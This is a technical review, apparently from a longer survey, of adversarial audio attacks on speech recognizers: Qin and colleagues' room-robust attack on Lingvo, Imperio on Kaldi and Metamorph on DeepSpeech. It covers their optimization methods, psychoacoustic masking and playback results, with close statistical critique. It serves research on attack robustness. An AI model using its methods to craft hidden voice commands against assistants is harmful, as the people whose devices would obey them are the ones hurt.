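A check in one room takes little computation, but a perturbation can pass it by luck. Suppose that it works in only 20% of rooms. The chance that it passes at least one of ten checks is

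$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%$$

and every pass may lower the limit further. The final limit of this stage, $\varepsilon_1$, is therefore likely to be too tight for a perturbation that has to work in most rooms.

The second stage starts from the perturbation found in the first, raises the limit on its size to $\varepsilon_1+\Delta$ and keeps it there for another 4,000 steps, with a much smaller learning rate. Qin and colleagues tried values of 300 and 400 for the margin $\Delta$, or roughly 1% of full scale. The gradient still comes from one room at a time, but the perturbation now succeeds only if Lingvo outputs the target sentence in all ten of a set of random rooms, which is redrawn at every step. The larger limit lets the perturbation move further into the region where Lingvo outputs the target, so a change of room is less likely to push it out.

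Ten out of ten is a demanding test if the optimizer runs it once. Over thousands of steps it becomes much easier to pass. A perturbation that works in half of all rooms has a chance of $0.5^{10}$, about one in a thousand, of working in ten random ones. With a check at each of the 4,000 steps, the chance of at least one pass is

$$1-(1-0.5^{10})^{4000}\approx 98\%$$

This treats the checks as independent and ignores how the perturbation changes between them. Still, it shows how an example can pass the test in ten training rooms but fail in a large share of new ones.

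### Pushing the perturbation under the hearing threshold

The perturbations from the second stage are easy to hear. An optional last stage hides them with auditory masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. Qin and colleagues cut the clean recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or 128 ms, and find the peaks in each window's spectrum. From these peaks and the ear's sensitivity in silence, they calculate a threshold $\theta_x(k)$ for each frequency $k$, below which a listener shouldn't notice an added sound.

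If $S_\delta(k)$ is the level of the perturbation at frequency $k$, the penalty for one window is

$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta)=\frac{1}{1025}\sum_{k=0}^{1024}\max\{S_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\}$$

Only the part of the perturbation above the threshold adds to the penalty. This stage drops the limit on individual samples, so the perturbation can be strong wherever the recording is loud enough to cover it. The optimizer minimizes

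$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mathcal{H}}\big[\ell(f((x+\delta)*h),t)\big]+\alpha\,\ell_\theta(x,\delta)$$

and adjusts the weight $\alpha$ as it goes. For 4,000 steps it favors quietness, doubling $\alpha$ whenever the attack works in four of ten random rooms and halving it periodically when the attack doesn't. It then resets $\alpha$ to a tiny value and spends 6,000 steps recovering robustness. In this part, $\alpha$ rises only when the attack works in eight of ten rooms, and only by a fifth each time. All the stages together take 16,000 steps. For 19% of the examples, the optimizer never found a masked version that worked in eight of ten rooms.

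### Does masking survive the room?

A listener in the room hears both the recording and the perturbation with echoes added, so the relevant threshold is that of the echoing recording. This threshold differs from room to room, and the optimizer would have to recalculate it at every step. Qin and colleagues instead calculate the threshold once, on the clean recording, and argue that it is roughly right for the echoing one.

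Their argument rests on the convolution theorem, by which a room multiplies the power of both signals at frequency $k$ by the same gain, $|H(k)|^2$. If the threshold rises and falls by the same factor, then

$$\text{power of }\delta*h\text{ at }k\;-\;\text{threshold for }x*h\text{ at }k\;\approx\;|H(k)|^2\times(\text{the same difference without the room})$$

where both quantities are powers rather than decibels. The gain is never negative, so a perturbation below the threshold in the clean file stays below it in the room. This holds for any RIR, including the one from the loudspeaker to a listener's ear, which is not the RIR that the microphone receives.

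The weak point is the assumption that the threshold changes by the same factor as the perturbation. The threshold at one frequency depends on loud sounds at neighboring frequencies, and a room can change the level at each frequency by a different amount. With the 5 ms echo from the earlier example, the room cuts 500 Hz by 6.0 dB and boosts 600 Hz by 3.5 dB. If a loud tone at 500 Hz masks a perturbation at 600 Hz, the room makes the tone quieter and the perturbation louder, which brings their levels about 9.5 dB closer together. A perturbation that was 5 dB below the threshold in the file would then be audible.

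The theorem is also exact only for the whole signal, while the threshold is computed from 128 ms windows. Qin and colleagues argue that most of an RIR's energy fits within a window, which is reasonable for moderate reverberation. If the energy decays exponentially, only about 1% of it arrives after 128 ms when the T60 is 0.4 seconds, but about 11% does when the T60 is 0.8 seconds.

The argument supports masking on average across frequencies, except where the room's response changes sharply from one frequency to the next. In a listening study, people easily heard noise in the robust examples, and most still heard noise after masking. The approximation can't explain all of the remaining noise, because the optimizer only penalizes sound above the threshold and can leave some there if the attack would fail without it.

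### Results in 100 further rooms

For the test, Qin and colleagues generated 1,000 random rooms for the optimization and 100 more from the same distribution. They attacked 100 utterances and passed the results through the further rooms to Lingvo:

| Audio in the simulated test rooms | Exact transcriptions | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 31.37% | 15.42% |
| Attack computed without rooms | 0% | not reported |
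| Robust attack, margin of 300 | 62.96% | 14.45% |
| Robust attack, margin of 400 | 64.64% | 13.83% |
| Robust attack with masking | 49.65% | 22.98% |

The percentages have two decimal places, which 100 trials can't produce, so each utterance was probably tested in each of the 100 rooms, for 10,000 trials per row.

The 0% applies both to Carlini and Wagner's attack and to a masked attack that Qin and colleagues computed on the file alone. Optimizing over rooms clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the robust perturbations were also allowed to be larger. A perturbation of the same size computed without rooms would have shown how much of the gain came from loudness. Yakura and Sakuma's experiments suggest that some of the gain could have come from loudness, since random noise during optimization partly substituted for their RIRs but required a much louder perturbation.

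Raising the margin from 300 to 400 added only 1.7 percentage points. The direction of this result agrees with Qin and colleagues' statement that a larger limit can always improve robustness. But they report neither the value of $\varepsilon_1$ nor error bars, so readers can't tell how much louder the perturbation became or whether the gain would hold for another 100 utterances. They also don't report an SNR, so readers can't directly compare the perturbation's loudness with that in Yakura and Sakuma's files.

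The 49.65% success rate for masking may also overstate how well the attack works. Qin and colleagues report it for the 81% of examples that masking could improve while keeping them robust. If their average leaves out the other 19%, counting those as failures would lower the rate to about 40%.

### What ordinary speech adds to the comparison

Lingvo transcribed the attacker's sentence exactly about twice as often as it transcribed real speech exactly in the same rooms, even though the attack has to work against what the speaker is actually saying. This is because nobody had optimized the real speech for Lingvo, whereas the perturbation was optimized over thousands of gradient steps, with echoes included, to push this network toward one particular sentence.

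The speech baseline is therefore not an upper bound on how well an attack can do, and is more useful as a check on how difficult the rooms were. The rooms would have been a weak test of robustness if Lingvo had transcribed ordinary speech perfectly, and a failed attack would have been hard to interpret if Lingvo had produced only nonsense. In fact, Lingvo got most words right but made at least one mistake in more than two thirds of sentences.

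Echoes did not cause all of those mistakes, since Lingvo also made mistakes in over 40% of a larger sample of 1,000 unaltered sentences without simulated echoes.

The word error rates are much closer together than the exact matches, at 14.45% for the attack with the smaller margin and 15.42% for speech. The attack must therefore have made more errors per failed sentence. If all sentences had the same length, the average WER among the failures would be

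$$\frac{14.45}{100-62.96}\approx 39\%\ \text{for the attack}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{15.42}{100-31.37}\approx 22\%\ \text{for speech}$$

In a 16-word sentence, that is about six wrong words compared with three or four. Lingvo's design may contribute to this, because it uses the earlier parts of a transcription as context for each new part, so one mistake can lead to others. This can also happen with ordinary speech, but there the audio still supports the right words after a mistake. Attack audio still contains what the speaker really said, which pulls Lingvo away from the target.

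The success rate is the relevant measure for an attacker who needs an exact command. More than a third of the trials failed, often by several words, though a WER of 14.45% could suggest that Lingvo nearly always came close to the target.

### Why held-out simulated rooms are not real rooms

Keeping 100 rooms out of the optimization guards against the dependence on particular RIRs that Ettenhofer and colleagues later found with small pools. Qin and colleagues used 1,000 rooms and 6,000 steps in the first two stages, or only about six gradients per room on average, so the attack had less opportunity to become dependent on particular rooms. In the test, it often worked in rooms the optimizer had never used.

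But the new rooms came from the same simulator. Let $s_{\text{train}}$ be the success rate in the training rooms, $s_{\text{sim}}$ the average over all rooms the simulator could generate, and $s_{\text{real}}$ the average over the real rooms an attacker cares about. Then

$$s_{\text{train}}-s_{\text{real}}=(s_{\text{train}}-s_{\text{sim}})+(s_{\text{sim}}-s_{\text{real}})$$

The 100 further rooms give an estimate of $s_{\text{sim}}$. Calculating the first difference also requires the success rate in the training rooms, which Qin and colleagues don't report. Neither rate gives any information about the second difference, and adding another 10,000 simulated rooms wouldn't change that.

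The second difference could be large because all 1,100 rooms share the simulator's omissions. The simulation only convolves the audio with an RIR, so it leaves out background noise and distortion from an overloaded loudspeaker. Qin and colleagues cite Pyroomacoustics for the simulator, and the 2017 version of that package assumes that loudspeakers emit and microphones pick up sound equally in all directions. Scheibler and colleagues, who wrote the package, called the missing directional patterns "critical to bridge the gap between simulation and experiments".

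They also state that the image-source method is accurate only when the wavelength is small compared with the reflecting surfaces. At 200 Hz the wavelength is 1.7 m, longer than many desks. They still consider the method's assumptions fairly close to reality in places such as offices, so there is no reason to expect the simulation to be useless. But a test inside the simulator can't show which of the omissions matter.

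Suppose a perturbation relies on frequencies around 7,000 Hz, which the attacker's small loudspeaker reproduces poorly. The simulator doesn't model the loudspeaker, so the perturbation could work in every simulated training and test room but fail in every real room where that loudspeaker is used. Qin and colleagues' attack lacks the band-pass filter that Yakura and Sakuma included to guard against this kind of failure.

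Qin and colleagues tested their examples in simulated rooms that they had not used for optimization. Yakura and Sakuma had not kept their test rooms separate in this way. Neither experiment measured success in an unseen real room.

### What happened outside the simulator

Qin and colleagues write in their conclusion that their robust examples "do not play fully over-the-air". The word "fully" suggests some partial success with a loudspeaker, but they report no playback trials. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) surveyed attacks on speech systems in *SoK* and emailed the researchers behind each attack to ask about conditions missing from the papers. Their table records that Qin and colleagues had not tested their attack with different distances, equipment or acoustic environments and believed it would not work under those conditions.

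The same survey also shows how easily readers can mistake the simulated result for a real one. Its tables list the attack as working only on files, but in the text Abdullah and colleagues include it among the few that can work over the air. The original paper's description of its test rooms as "highly-realistic" may have encouraged this mistake.

Szurley and Kolter (2019) also used simulated rooms in their attack on DeepSpeech, described in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*. They did play the results through a loudspeaker, but in an anechoic chamber, a room built to absorb echoes. This tested the effect of the equipment but not the reverberation that the simulated rooms were meant to prepare the attack for. When Ettenhofer and colleagues tried a similar method in an ordinary office in 2023, none of their files produced the exact target in the main tests.

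## Imperio (2020): one attack computed for many simulated rooms

Schönherr and colleagues wanted Imperio to produce an audio file that would work in many rooms without the attacker visiting any of them. Like Qin and colleagues' attack, Imperio uses rooms generated by an image-source simulator, but Schönherr and colleagues also played the resulting audio through a loudspeaker in ordinary rooms. They posted the paper in August 2019 and published the final version in December 2020.

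Imperio extends a file-only attack on Kaldi by the same group, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018). The group trained Kaldi on more than 80 hours of people reading from the Wall Street Journal, with a dictionary of over 100,000 words. The WER was about 2% when Kaldi received the altered speech as files and the optimizer could make audible changes. Imperio's best average WER over the air is 33%.

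### Ten random numbers for each room

Schönherr and colleagues draw each of the simulator's ten inputs from a uniform distribution. They draw the room's size and T60 first, then the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone within the room.

They used two sets of ranges. The generic one is for an attacker who knows nothing about the room, and the adapted one is meant to resemble the lab where they ran most of their tests:

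| Parameter | Generic range | Adapted range | Real lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2–15 m | 6–10 m | about 8 m |
| Width | 2–15 m | 5–9 m | about 7 m |
| Height | 2–5 m | 3–5 m | about 2.8 m |
| T60 | 0–1.0 s | 0.2–0.6 s | adjustable; tests at 0.42, 0.51 and 0.65 s |

The generic range runs from a large closet to a hall of 225 m². The draws are not quite uniform, because the simulator could not produce every combination of size and T60. When it failed, Schönherr, Zeiler and colleagues drew a new T60, as they mention in *Robust Over-the-Air Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2019), an early draft of the Imperio paper. The failures probably come from Sabine's formula, a common way to convert a T60 into wall absorption. By that formula, a room of 15 by 15 by 5 m has a T60 of 0.24 s even if its walls absorb everything, so no amount of absorption gives a shorter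 one. Very short reverberation times therefore occur only in the smaller simulated rooms.

Unlike Yakura and Sakuma's algorithm, Imperio's has no band-pass filter and adds no noise, so the simulated room is the only distortion during optimization.

### The room as the first layer of the network

The 2018 attack had already turned Kaldi's feature extraction into network layers. Imperio puts one more layer in front, which convolves the audio with an RIR. If $x_h$ is the audio after this layer, $\chi$ the features and $f$ the output of Kaldi's network, the gradient for the audio file is

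$$\nabla_x L=\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(\chi)}\cdot\frac{\partial f(\chi)}{\partial \chi}\cdot\frac{\partial \chi}{\partial x_h}\cdot\frac{\partial x_h}{\partial x}$$

Only the last factor is new. Its entries are the values of the RIR, so the layer needs no training. To move the attack to another room, the algorithm replaces these values and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

### When the optimizer stops

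The algorithm draws a room, loads its RIR into the first layer and takes ten gradient steps. It then convolves the current version of the file with a separate RIR, $h_{\text{test}}$, and has Kaldi transcribe the result. If the transcription matches the target, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it draws another room and continues, for up to 2,000 iterations.

An "iteration" here most likely means one room. In the published pseudocode, the counter goes up once per room, which allows 20,000 gradient steps. The text could also mean 2,000 gradient steps, and therefore only 200 rooms. With RIRs of 512 samples, a full run took about 80 minutes for ten seconds of audio, or about 0.24 seconds per gradient step if an iteration is one room.

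The optimizer never computes a gradient through $h_{\text{test}}$, so it can't fit the perturbation to that room directly. But the generic attack checks each example against a single room, drawn once at the start. The algorithm will stop early if that room is easy, with a short T60 and the microphone close to the loudspeaker, and may run to the limit without passing if it is hard. The 20 examples in a test can therefore differ a good deal in how many rooms the optimizer has used.

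Stopping early keeps the perturbation quieter. Imperio's basic version has no cap on loudness, and Schönherr and colleagues note that every iteration adds distortion. Another version they describe keeps most changes below the threshold of hearing but has a higher WER.

### How much of the echo the simulation has to include

In the main playback tests, the loudspeaker and microphone were about 3 m apart in the lab, going by their coordinates. This is six times the distance Yakura and Sakuma used. For a room of this size with a T60 of 0.42 s, direct sound and echoes would be equally strong about 1.1 m from the loudspeaker, according to a textbook formula and assuming that the loudspeaker radiates equally in all directions. At 3 m, the echoes would together carry about seven times the energy of the direct sound.

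Schönherr and colleagues used simulated RIRs of 512, 1,024 or 8,192 samples, which last 32, 64 and 512 ms at a sampling rate of 16 kHz. I inferred that rate from the same early draft, which equates 256 samples with 16 ms. The draft also names the simulator, an AudioLabs implementation of the image-source method, and the example code for AudioLabs Erlangen's *RIR Generator* uses the same rate.

The shortest is less than a tenth of any T60 in the lab. If sound energy decays exponentially, the share that arrives more than $t$ seconds after the decay begins is

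$$10^{-6t/T_{60}}$$

With a T60 of 0.42 s, cutting the response at 32 ms removes 35% of the energy, and cutting it at 64 ms removes 12%. With a T60 of 0.65 s, the losses are 51% and 26%. Cutting at 512 ms removes almost nothing in either case. The real losses are somewhat larger because the response also includes the sound's travel time to the microphone, which is nearly 9 ms at 3 m.

With an RIR of 512 samples, the attack is optimized against sound spilling over from the last few frames but never against a long tail, even when the simulated room has a T60 of one second. This matters because a long tail adds sound from earlier frames, so its effect depends on what came before. An RIR much shorter than one of Kaldi's frames only multiplies each frequency by a fixed factor, which becomes a constant added to each feature after the logarithm.

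For each condition, Schönherr and colleagues computed 20 examples with the generic ranges, hid the target text in recordings of speech and played each example five times. The fractions show how many examples Kaldi transcribed without error:

| T60 of the lab | 512 samples (32 ms) | 1,024 samples (64 ms) | 8,192 samples (512 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 42.2%, 5/20 | 34.9%, 5/20 | 33.3%, 2/20 |
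| 0.51 s | 68.9%, 1/20 | 56.4%, 2/20 | 42.0%, 2/20 |
| 0.65 s | 91.6%, 0/20 | 88.0%, 0/20 | 68.7%, 2/20 |

WER falls with every increase in response length, and the pattern fits the energy calculation. Increasing the length from 64 to 512 ms lowers WER by only 1.6 percentage points at a T60 of 0.42 s, where the shorter response already includes most of the energy, but by 14.4 points at 0.51 s and 19.3 points at 0.65 s.

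The number of fully successful examples does not follow the same pattern as the WER. The column totals are 6, 7 and 6 successes out of 60. At 0.42 s, the longest response has the lowest WER but also the fewest successes, though 20 examples are too few to conclude much from this. Rough 95% intervals are 11–47% for 5 successes out of 20 and 3–30% for 2 out of 20. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 41% of the time.

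Louder perturbations may explain part of the lower WER. The average segmental SNR was 7.6 dB for impulse responses of 512 samples and 3.2 dB for those of 8,192, so the perturbations for the longest responses had almost three times as much power relative to the recording. Computing them also took four times as long, or more than five hours per example at the maximum number of iterations.

Clipping, which happens when a perturbation pushes samples past the largest value a sound file can hold, also complicates the results. Before the playback tests, Schönherr and colleagues removed examples that clipped too much. They don't report how many, but the published percentages suggest how many target words remained. Every WER for 8,192 samples, both in the lab and in the other test rooms, matches a multiple of 1/150 after rounding, as it would if Kaldi had to transcribe 30 target words in each of five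 plays. The figures for 512 samples fit 45 words per play, and those for 1,024 samples fit 55.

These totals would be equal if each column still included all 20 examples with the same target texts. The averages therefore seem to cover different numbers of examples, and the 8,192-sample version, which had the loudest perturbations, seems to have lost the most. Examples that need a lot of distortion are probably also the hardest to get right, so removing them would make that version's WER look better than it is. The success counts avoid this problem because an unplayable file counts as a failure for the attacker and the denominator stays at 20.

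### Does it help to know the room?

Schönherr and colleagues then compared the generic attack with the adapted one, using RIRs of 512 samples and three kinds of recording. The generic result for speech is the same as in the earlier table for a T60 of 0.42 s, so they presumably used that setting:

| Original recording | Generic | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 61.1%, 1/20 | 63.2%, 2/20 |
| Speech | 42.2%, 5/20 | 65.0%, 2/20 |
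| Birdsong | 71.7%, 0/20 | 84.5%, 2/20 |
| Average WER and total successes | 58.3%, 6/60 | 70.9%, 6/60 |

*Imperio* concludes that the generic version of the attack "clearly outperforms" the adapted one and gives an attacker a better chance of success. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's October 2019 press release, *How voice assistants follow inaudible commands*, describes the generic attack as working "equally well or even better".

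The average WER supports the stronger claim, but the success counts don't. Imperio defines success as a WER of 0%, and the generic and adapted attacks each succeeded 6 times out of 60. The generic attack succeeded more often with speech and the adapted attack with music and birdsong, but never by more than three examples.

The differences in WER are also uncertain, because the paper doesn't report how much WER varied between examples. A standard deviation of 35 percentage points is plausible when some examples are perfect and others fail completely. With that value, the difference between two averages of 20 examples would have a standard error of about 11 points. The 22.8-point gap for speech would be about two standard errors and might be real, but the gaps of 12.8 points for birdsong and 2.1 points for music could easily be due to chance. In another version of the paper, which also lists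 results for perturbations limited by hearing thresholds, the adapted attack has the lower WER for speech, at 63.7% against 70.0%.

The adapted attack also simulated the wrong ceiling heights, 3 to 5 m, when the lab's ceiling is about 2.8 m high. With the loudspeaker and microphone at their actual positions, the ceiling echo in the lab arrives about 4.1 ms after the direct sound, but under a ceiling of 3 to 5 m it would arrive 5.0 to 15.3 ms after. The effect may be small, because the simulation also varies the positions, and other positions can produce a 4.1 ms delay. But the generic range of heights includes the true one, so comparing the two attacks is a poor test of whether accurate knowledge of a room is useful.

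The paper is also inconsistent about which RIR the stopping check used in the adapted runs. According to the text, it was measured in the lab, but the label in the table indicates one from the adapted distribution. The text is probably right, because the version of the paper with the hearing-threshold results lists the same three WERs under the label for the measured RIR.

In that case, the two versions differed in both their range of training rooms and the room used to decide when to stop. A simulated check room with a T60 near one second would be harder than the lab, so the optimizer would run for longer. Some of the generic attack's advantage could come from the extra optimization. However, the loudness of the perturbations shows little sign of this, since the segmental SNRs of the two versions differ by at most 0.6 dB for any kind of recording.

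The 2019 draft contains a cleaner comparison. Schönherr and colleagues computed examples from 100 eight-second music clips, always using an RIR measured in a real room as the check. They compared the ranges that later became the adapted ones with a tighter set of 7–9 m by 6–8 m, a T60 of 0.2–0.4 s and a height of 2.5–3 m, which includes the real ceiling height. When they played the examples in the lab, the tighter set did better, with a WER of 70.7% against 71.1% for RIRs of 512 samples and 66.3% against 72.7% for 1,024. It did slightly worse when they changed the lab's reverberation (80.0% against 78.0%) and, in a separate test, when they moved the equipment (74.6% against 72.0%).

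So a close match seems to have helped slightly in its intended room and hurt slightly when conditions changed. All of these differences are small, as is the final paper's difference for music. A later experiment by Ettenhofer and colleagues suggests the opposite of Imperio's main result, since they lowered the WER by narrowing the range of reverberation times to suit their office.

An attacker would only need the generic attack to match one tailored to the room, because the generic attack requires no information about the room. These results don't suggest that doing without that information greatly reduces the chance of a perfect transcription, but they are too few to show that it increases the chance.

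### A lecture room, a meeting room and an office

Schönherr and colleagues also played generic examples outside the lab, in a lecture room of about 77 m², a meeting room of 38 m² and an office of 31 m². The optimization used no measurements from these places, and nothing in the paper suggests that they helped to choose the examples. They therefore count as unseen rooms, unlike Yakura and Sakuma's meeting room. All the examples were based on speech, with RIRs of 8,192 samples:

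| Room | With line of sight | Without line of sight |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture room | 40.0%, 2/20 | 71.3%, 0/20 |
| Meeting room | 55.3%, 1/20 | 62.0%, 0/20 |
| Office | 74.0%, 1/20 | 82.7%, 1/20 |

With a clear path between loudspeaker and microphone, 4 of 60 trials (about 7%) produced a perfect transcription. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 16%. They probably aren't, because the test was meant to play the same examples in different rooms, so the true uncertainty is larger.

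The lecture room had the longest reverberation time (T60) of the three rooms and the lowest WER. This surprised Schönherr and colleagues, since a longer T60 had raised the WER at every RIR length in the lab. Differences in room size and equipment placement may have mattered more. In a larger room with the same T60, for example, the direct sound stays stronger than the echoes over a greater distance.

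The other version of the paper gives the lecture-room result as 20% of examples, although the WER is the same 40.0%. This would fit the evidence about clipping if only 10 of the 20 examples were playable and 2 of them worked. In the same version, increasing the RIR length from 512 to 8,192 samples lowered the WER from 68.0% to 40.0% in the lecture room, from 76.9% to 55.3% in the meeting room and from 92.0% to 74.0% in the office. Longer RIRs therefore helped outside the lab too, though the same clipped examples may be missing from all of these averages.

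To block the line of sight in the lecture and meeting rooms, Schönherr and colleagues put the loudspeaker under a table. For the office, they put it outside the room and left the door open. One example still worked there, even though it was computed without any knowledge of the building. The effect of an obstacle depends heavily on the arrangement. In the published test, the meeting room's WER rose by only 6.7 points, to 62.0%. A second blocked arrangement in the same room, which appears only in the other version of the paper, produced a WER of 91.3%.

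Schönherr and colleagues conclude that one version of an example is enough to cover a wide range of rooms. The counts don't establish this, because they don't show which examples worked in which rooms. The four successes with line of sight could come from two examples, one that worked in all three rooms and one that worked in a single room, or from four examples that each worked in one room. Only the first case would be evidence that the same file can work in different rooms, because in the second, every successful example would have failed in the other two.

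### Is one working example enough?

Schönherr and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates look high, but argue that an attacker needs only one example that works. They recommend computing a set of examples with the same target text and choosing the most robust ones.

A single perfect transcription in an unseen room is enough to show that Kaldi was vulnerable to this kind of attack, and Imperio produced several. How useful the attack is depends on how many attempts the attacker gets.

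Suppose that the attacker can play file after file and that each has the 7% chance observed in the three rooms. A 90% chance of at least one success then takes

$$\frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-4/60)}\approx 33.4$$

or 34 different examples. That assumes five plays of each, because an example apparently counted as successful if any of its five plays worked. If successful examples worked every time, 34 plays would be enough. If they worked only once in five, the chance per play would be 1.3% and the attacker would need about 172. With ten-second clips, that is between 6 and 29 minutes of audio with loud static in it. The estimate also treats failures as independent, and in a room that is bad for every example, further attempts would add little.

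An attacker with only one attempt has to pick the right file beforehand. Testing candidates in the target room requires the access that Imperio was designed to make unnecessary, and that Schönherr and colleagues criticized Yakura and Sakuma for requiring. Testing them in a simulator or another room helps only if success there predicts success in the target room. In the 2019 draft, Schönherr and colleagues write that examples with a WER of 0% in simulated playback were more likely to work in the real lab, but don't say how much more likely.

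## Metamorph (2020): measured playback channels instead of simulated rooms

Imperio simulated the room but not the loudspeaker or the microphone. Chen and colleagues first measured how much damage the equipment and the room each do, then computed Metamorph's perturbations from recorded impulse responses, which contain the effects of both. They published the attack in February 2020 and, like Yakura and Sakuma, targeted DeepSpeech. Chen and colleagues used Mozilla's implementation, *Project DeepSpeech*, which has since ended and whose code has been read-only since June 2025.

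### Separating the equipment from the room

To measure a playback path, Chen and colleagues played a tone that sweeps from 20 Hz to 20 kHz and divided the spectrum of the recording by the spectrum of the original. The result is a product of three responses:

$$H(k)=\frac{Y(k)}{X(k)}=S(k)\,R(k)\,M(k)$$

where $S$ belongs to the loudspeaker, $R$ to the room and $M$ to the microphone. One measurement can't tell them apart, so the first experiment took place in an anechoic chamber, where there are no echoes and $R$ is nearly flat. A high-end loudspeaker kept $S$ fairly flat too, which left mostly the coloring of the microphone.

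At 0.5 m, four phones had similar response curves up to 8 kHz, probably because manufacturers design phone microphones for speech. But between 2 and 4 kHz, the iPhone 8's response varied by 6 dB and the Samsung Galaxy S7's by 3 dB. Six decibels is a factor of two in amplitude, about as much as the single echo removed at 500 Hz in the earlier example.

Chen and colleagues then played files made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which does not account for playback. In the chamber, every transcription from every phone contained wrong characters, so the attack failed even without echoes.

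Metamorph attributes the failure to the way the equipment colors the sound. Lower volume and background noise look unlikely as explanations. Making a file quieter didn't change its transcription, because DeepSpeech normalizes the volume, and mixing in voices, music or engine noise did little harm as long as the noise was more than 26 dB below the attack audio. But playback also shifts the frame boundaries, and the chamber test doesn't separate that effect from coloring.

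Metamorph next took measurements in an office, a corridor and a home. At 0.5 m, where the direct sound dominates, the three response curves were moderately uneven and resembled one another. The share of target characters that DeepSpeech transcribed correctly was only slightly lower in the office than in the chamber. The home was too small for the 8 m test. In the office and corridor at that distance, the curves were more uneven and differed from each other, and the file-only attack never succeeded.

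A rough calculation shows why distance matters so much. Between 0.5 and 8 m, the direct sound weakens by

$$20\log_{10}\frac{8}{0.5}\approx 24\ \text{dB}$$

while the dense tail of echoes is about equally loud throughout a room. The echoes therefore gain about 24 dB on the direct sound. The coloring of the equipment stays the same at any distance, so an attacker can compensate for much of it in advance.

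### Playback with no echoes at all

Szurley and Kolter's 2019 test is a useful contrast because it was done in a chamber without echoes. They simulated rooms during optimization and added a band-pass filter from 100 to 7,500 Hz. Their recognizer was a version of DeepSpeech they had trained themselves.

With the microphone close to the loudspeaker, the recording clipped and the transcription had many errors. Moving the microphone away reduced them. Clipping is nonlinear, so convolution with an RIR, which is a linear operation, can't reproduce it. In the chamber, the extra distance mainly made the sound quieter, whereas in an office it would also have made the echoes stronger relative to the direct sound.

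At sound levels between 60 and 70 dB, they report a WER of 3.0 with greedy decoding and 4.0 with a language model, without giving units. These are probably counts of wrong words, because in another test three of four transcriptions were perfect and the average was 0.5. The fourth must have scored 2, and an error of 2% isn't possible in a phrase of a few words. If the target was "open the door", as in their tests on files, an average of three or four wrong words means the attack mostly failed even without echoes.

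The test with three perfect transcriptions used two loudspeakers four inches apart, one for the original speech and one for the perturbation, with the microphone six inches away. Szurley and Kolter describe the attack in their abstract as robust in "multiple environments", but report playback only in the chamber.

### Phase one: averaging over 370 recorded channels

Metamorph uses 370 impulse responses from four public collections. They cover 21 environments, with the loudspeaker and microphone at most 3 m apart. Yakura and Sakuma had used a larger set, drawn partly from the same collections, so the number of recordings doesn't explain Metamorph's longer range.

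The first phase is the familiar average over rooms, with a penalty $D(\delta)$ for audible distortion:

$$\min_\delta\;\alpha D(\delta)+L_{\text{ctc}},\qquad L_{\text{ctc}}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell\big(f((x+\delta)*h_i),\,t\big)$$

Here $M$ is 370 and $\ell$ is the CTC loss. Each $h_i$ is a recording, so the average covers equipment as well as rooms.

With this phase alone, DeepSpeech transcribed no complete target phrase beyond 2 m, though it got about 90% of the target's characters right at 2 m and more than half at 4 m. Chen and colleagues concluded that the perturbation depended on peculiarities of the 370 recordings, and they designed a second phase to remove that dependence.

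### Phase two: making the channels hard to tell apart

The second phase uses an idea from domain adaptation, a family of methods for making a model trained on one kind of data work on another. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) applies domain adaptation to image classifiers, where a typical problem is to train on synthetic images and then classify photographs. It adds a second network, the domain classifier, that predicts which kind of image the model's internal features came from. Training changes the features to make this prediction harder while the model keeps doing its main task. The remaining information should be common to both kinds of image.

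Metamorph's domain classifier receives the same spectral features as DeepSpeech, computed from $(x+\delta)*h_i$, along with DeepSpeech's own outputs. Its task is to tell which of the 21 environments $h_i$ came from. Chen and colleagues defined these by the room, the recording equipment and the distance in steps of one metre. If $L_d$ is the classifier's loss and $\theta$ its parameters, the two sides update in opposite directions:

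$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\mu\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta},\qquad \delta\leftarrow\delta-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{ctc}}}{\partial\delta}-\beta\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\delta}\right)$$

The classifier gets better at recognizing the channel, and the perturbation changes to confuse it. DeepSpeech itself stays fixed.

The two positions in the single-echo example show how this might help. A perturbation with a lot of energy at 500 Hz is easy to tell apart at the two positions because that energy arrives three times as strong at the second as at the first. Energy at 1,000 Hz arrives equally strong at both, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The term $-\beta L_d$ should therefore favor sounds that the measured channels alter in similar ways.

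This approach may be limited for two reasons. Ganin and Lempitsky train the network that produces the features, so it can learn to discard information about the domain, whereas Metamorph can change only the perturbation. The room also alters the original recording, and the perturbation can at best mask part of that effect. Chen and colleagues don't report their classifier's accuracy before or after this phase, so it's unclear how much channel information the phase removed.

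The other reason concerns the new room. Ganin and Lempitsky relate their method to a bound of the form

$$\text{error in the new domain}\;\le\;\text{error in the old domain}+\tfrac12\,d(\text{old},\text{new})+C$$

where $d$ measures how different the features of the two domains are, and $C$ is a constant. They have unlabelled examples from the new domain, so their classifier can compare the two directly. An attacker who has never recorded anything in the victim's room can't do that. Metamorph makes 21 known environments more alike and relies on the hope that a new one will resemble them.

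The second phase also adds a term against overfitting. Chen and colleagues noticed that many characters lost in playback had been very likely in the file, with a probability of around 0.9, and had dropped to around 0.1 in the recording. They therefore add small noises during optimization and penalize any change in DeepSpeech's output:

$$L_{\text{of}}=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{JSD}\big(s_i\,\|\,s_i^{\,n}\big)$$

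Here $s_i$ is the output for channel $i$, $s_i^{\,n}$ is the output after adding noise $n$, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the two are identical. The full objective is

$$\min_\delta\;\alpha D(\delta)+L_{\text{ctc}}+\gamma L_{\text{of}}-\beta L_d$$

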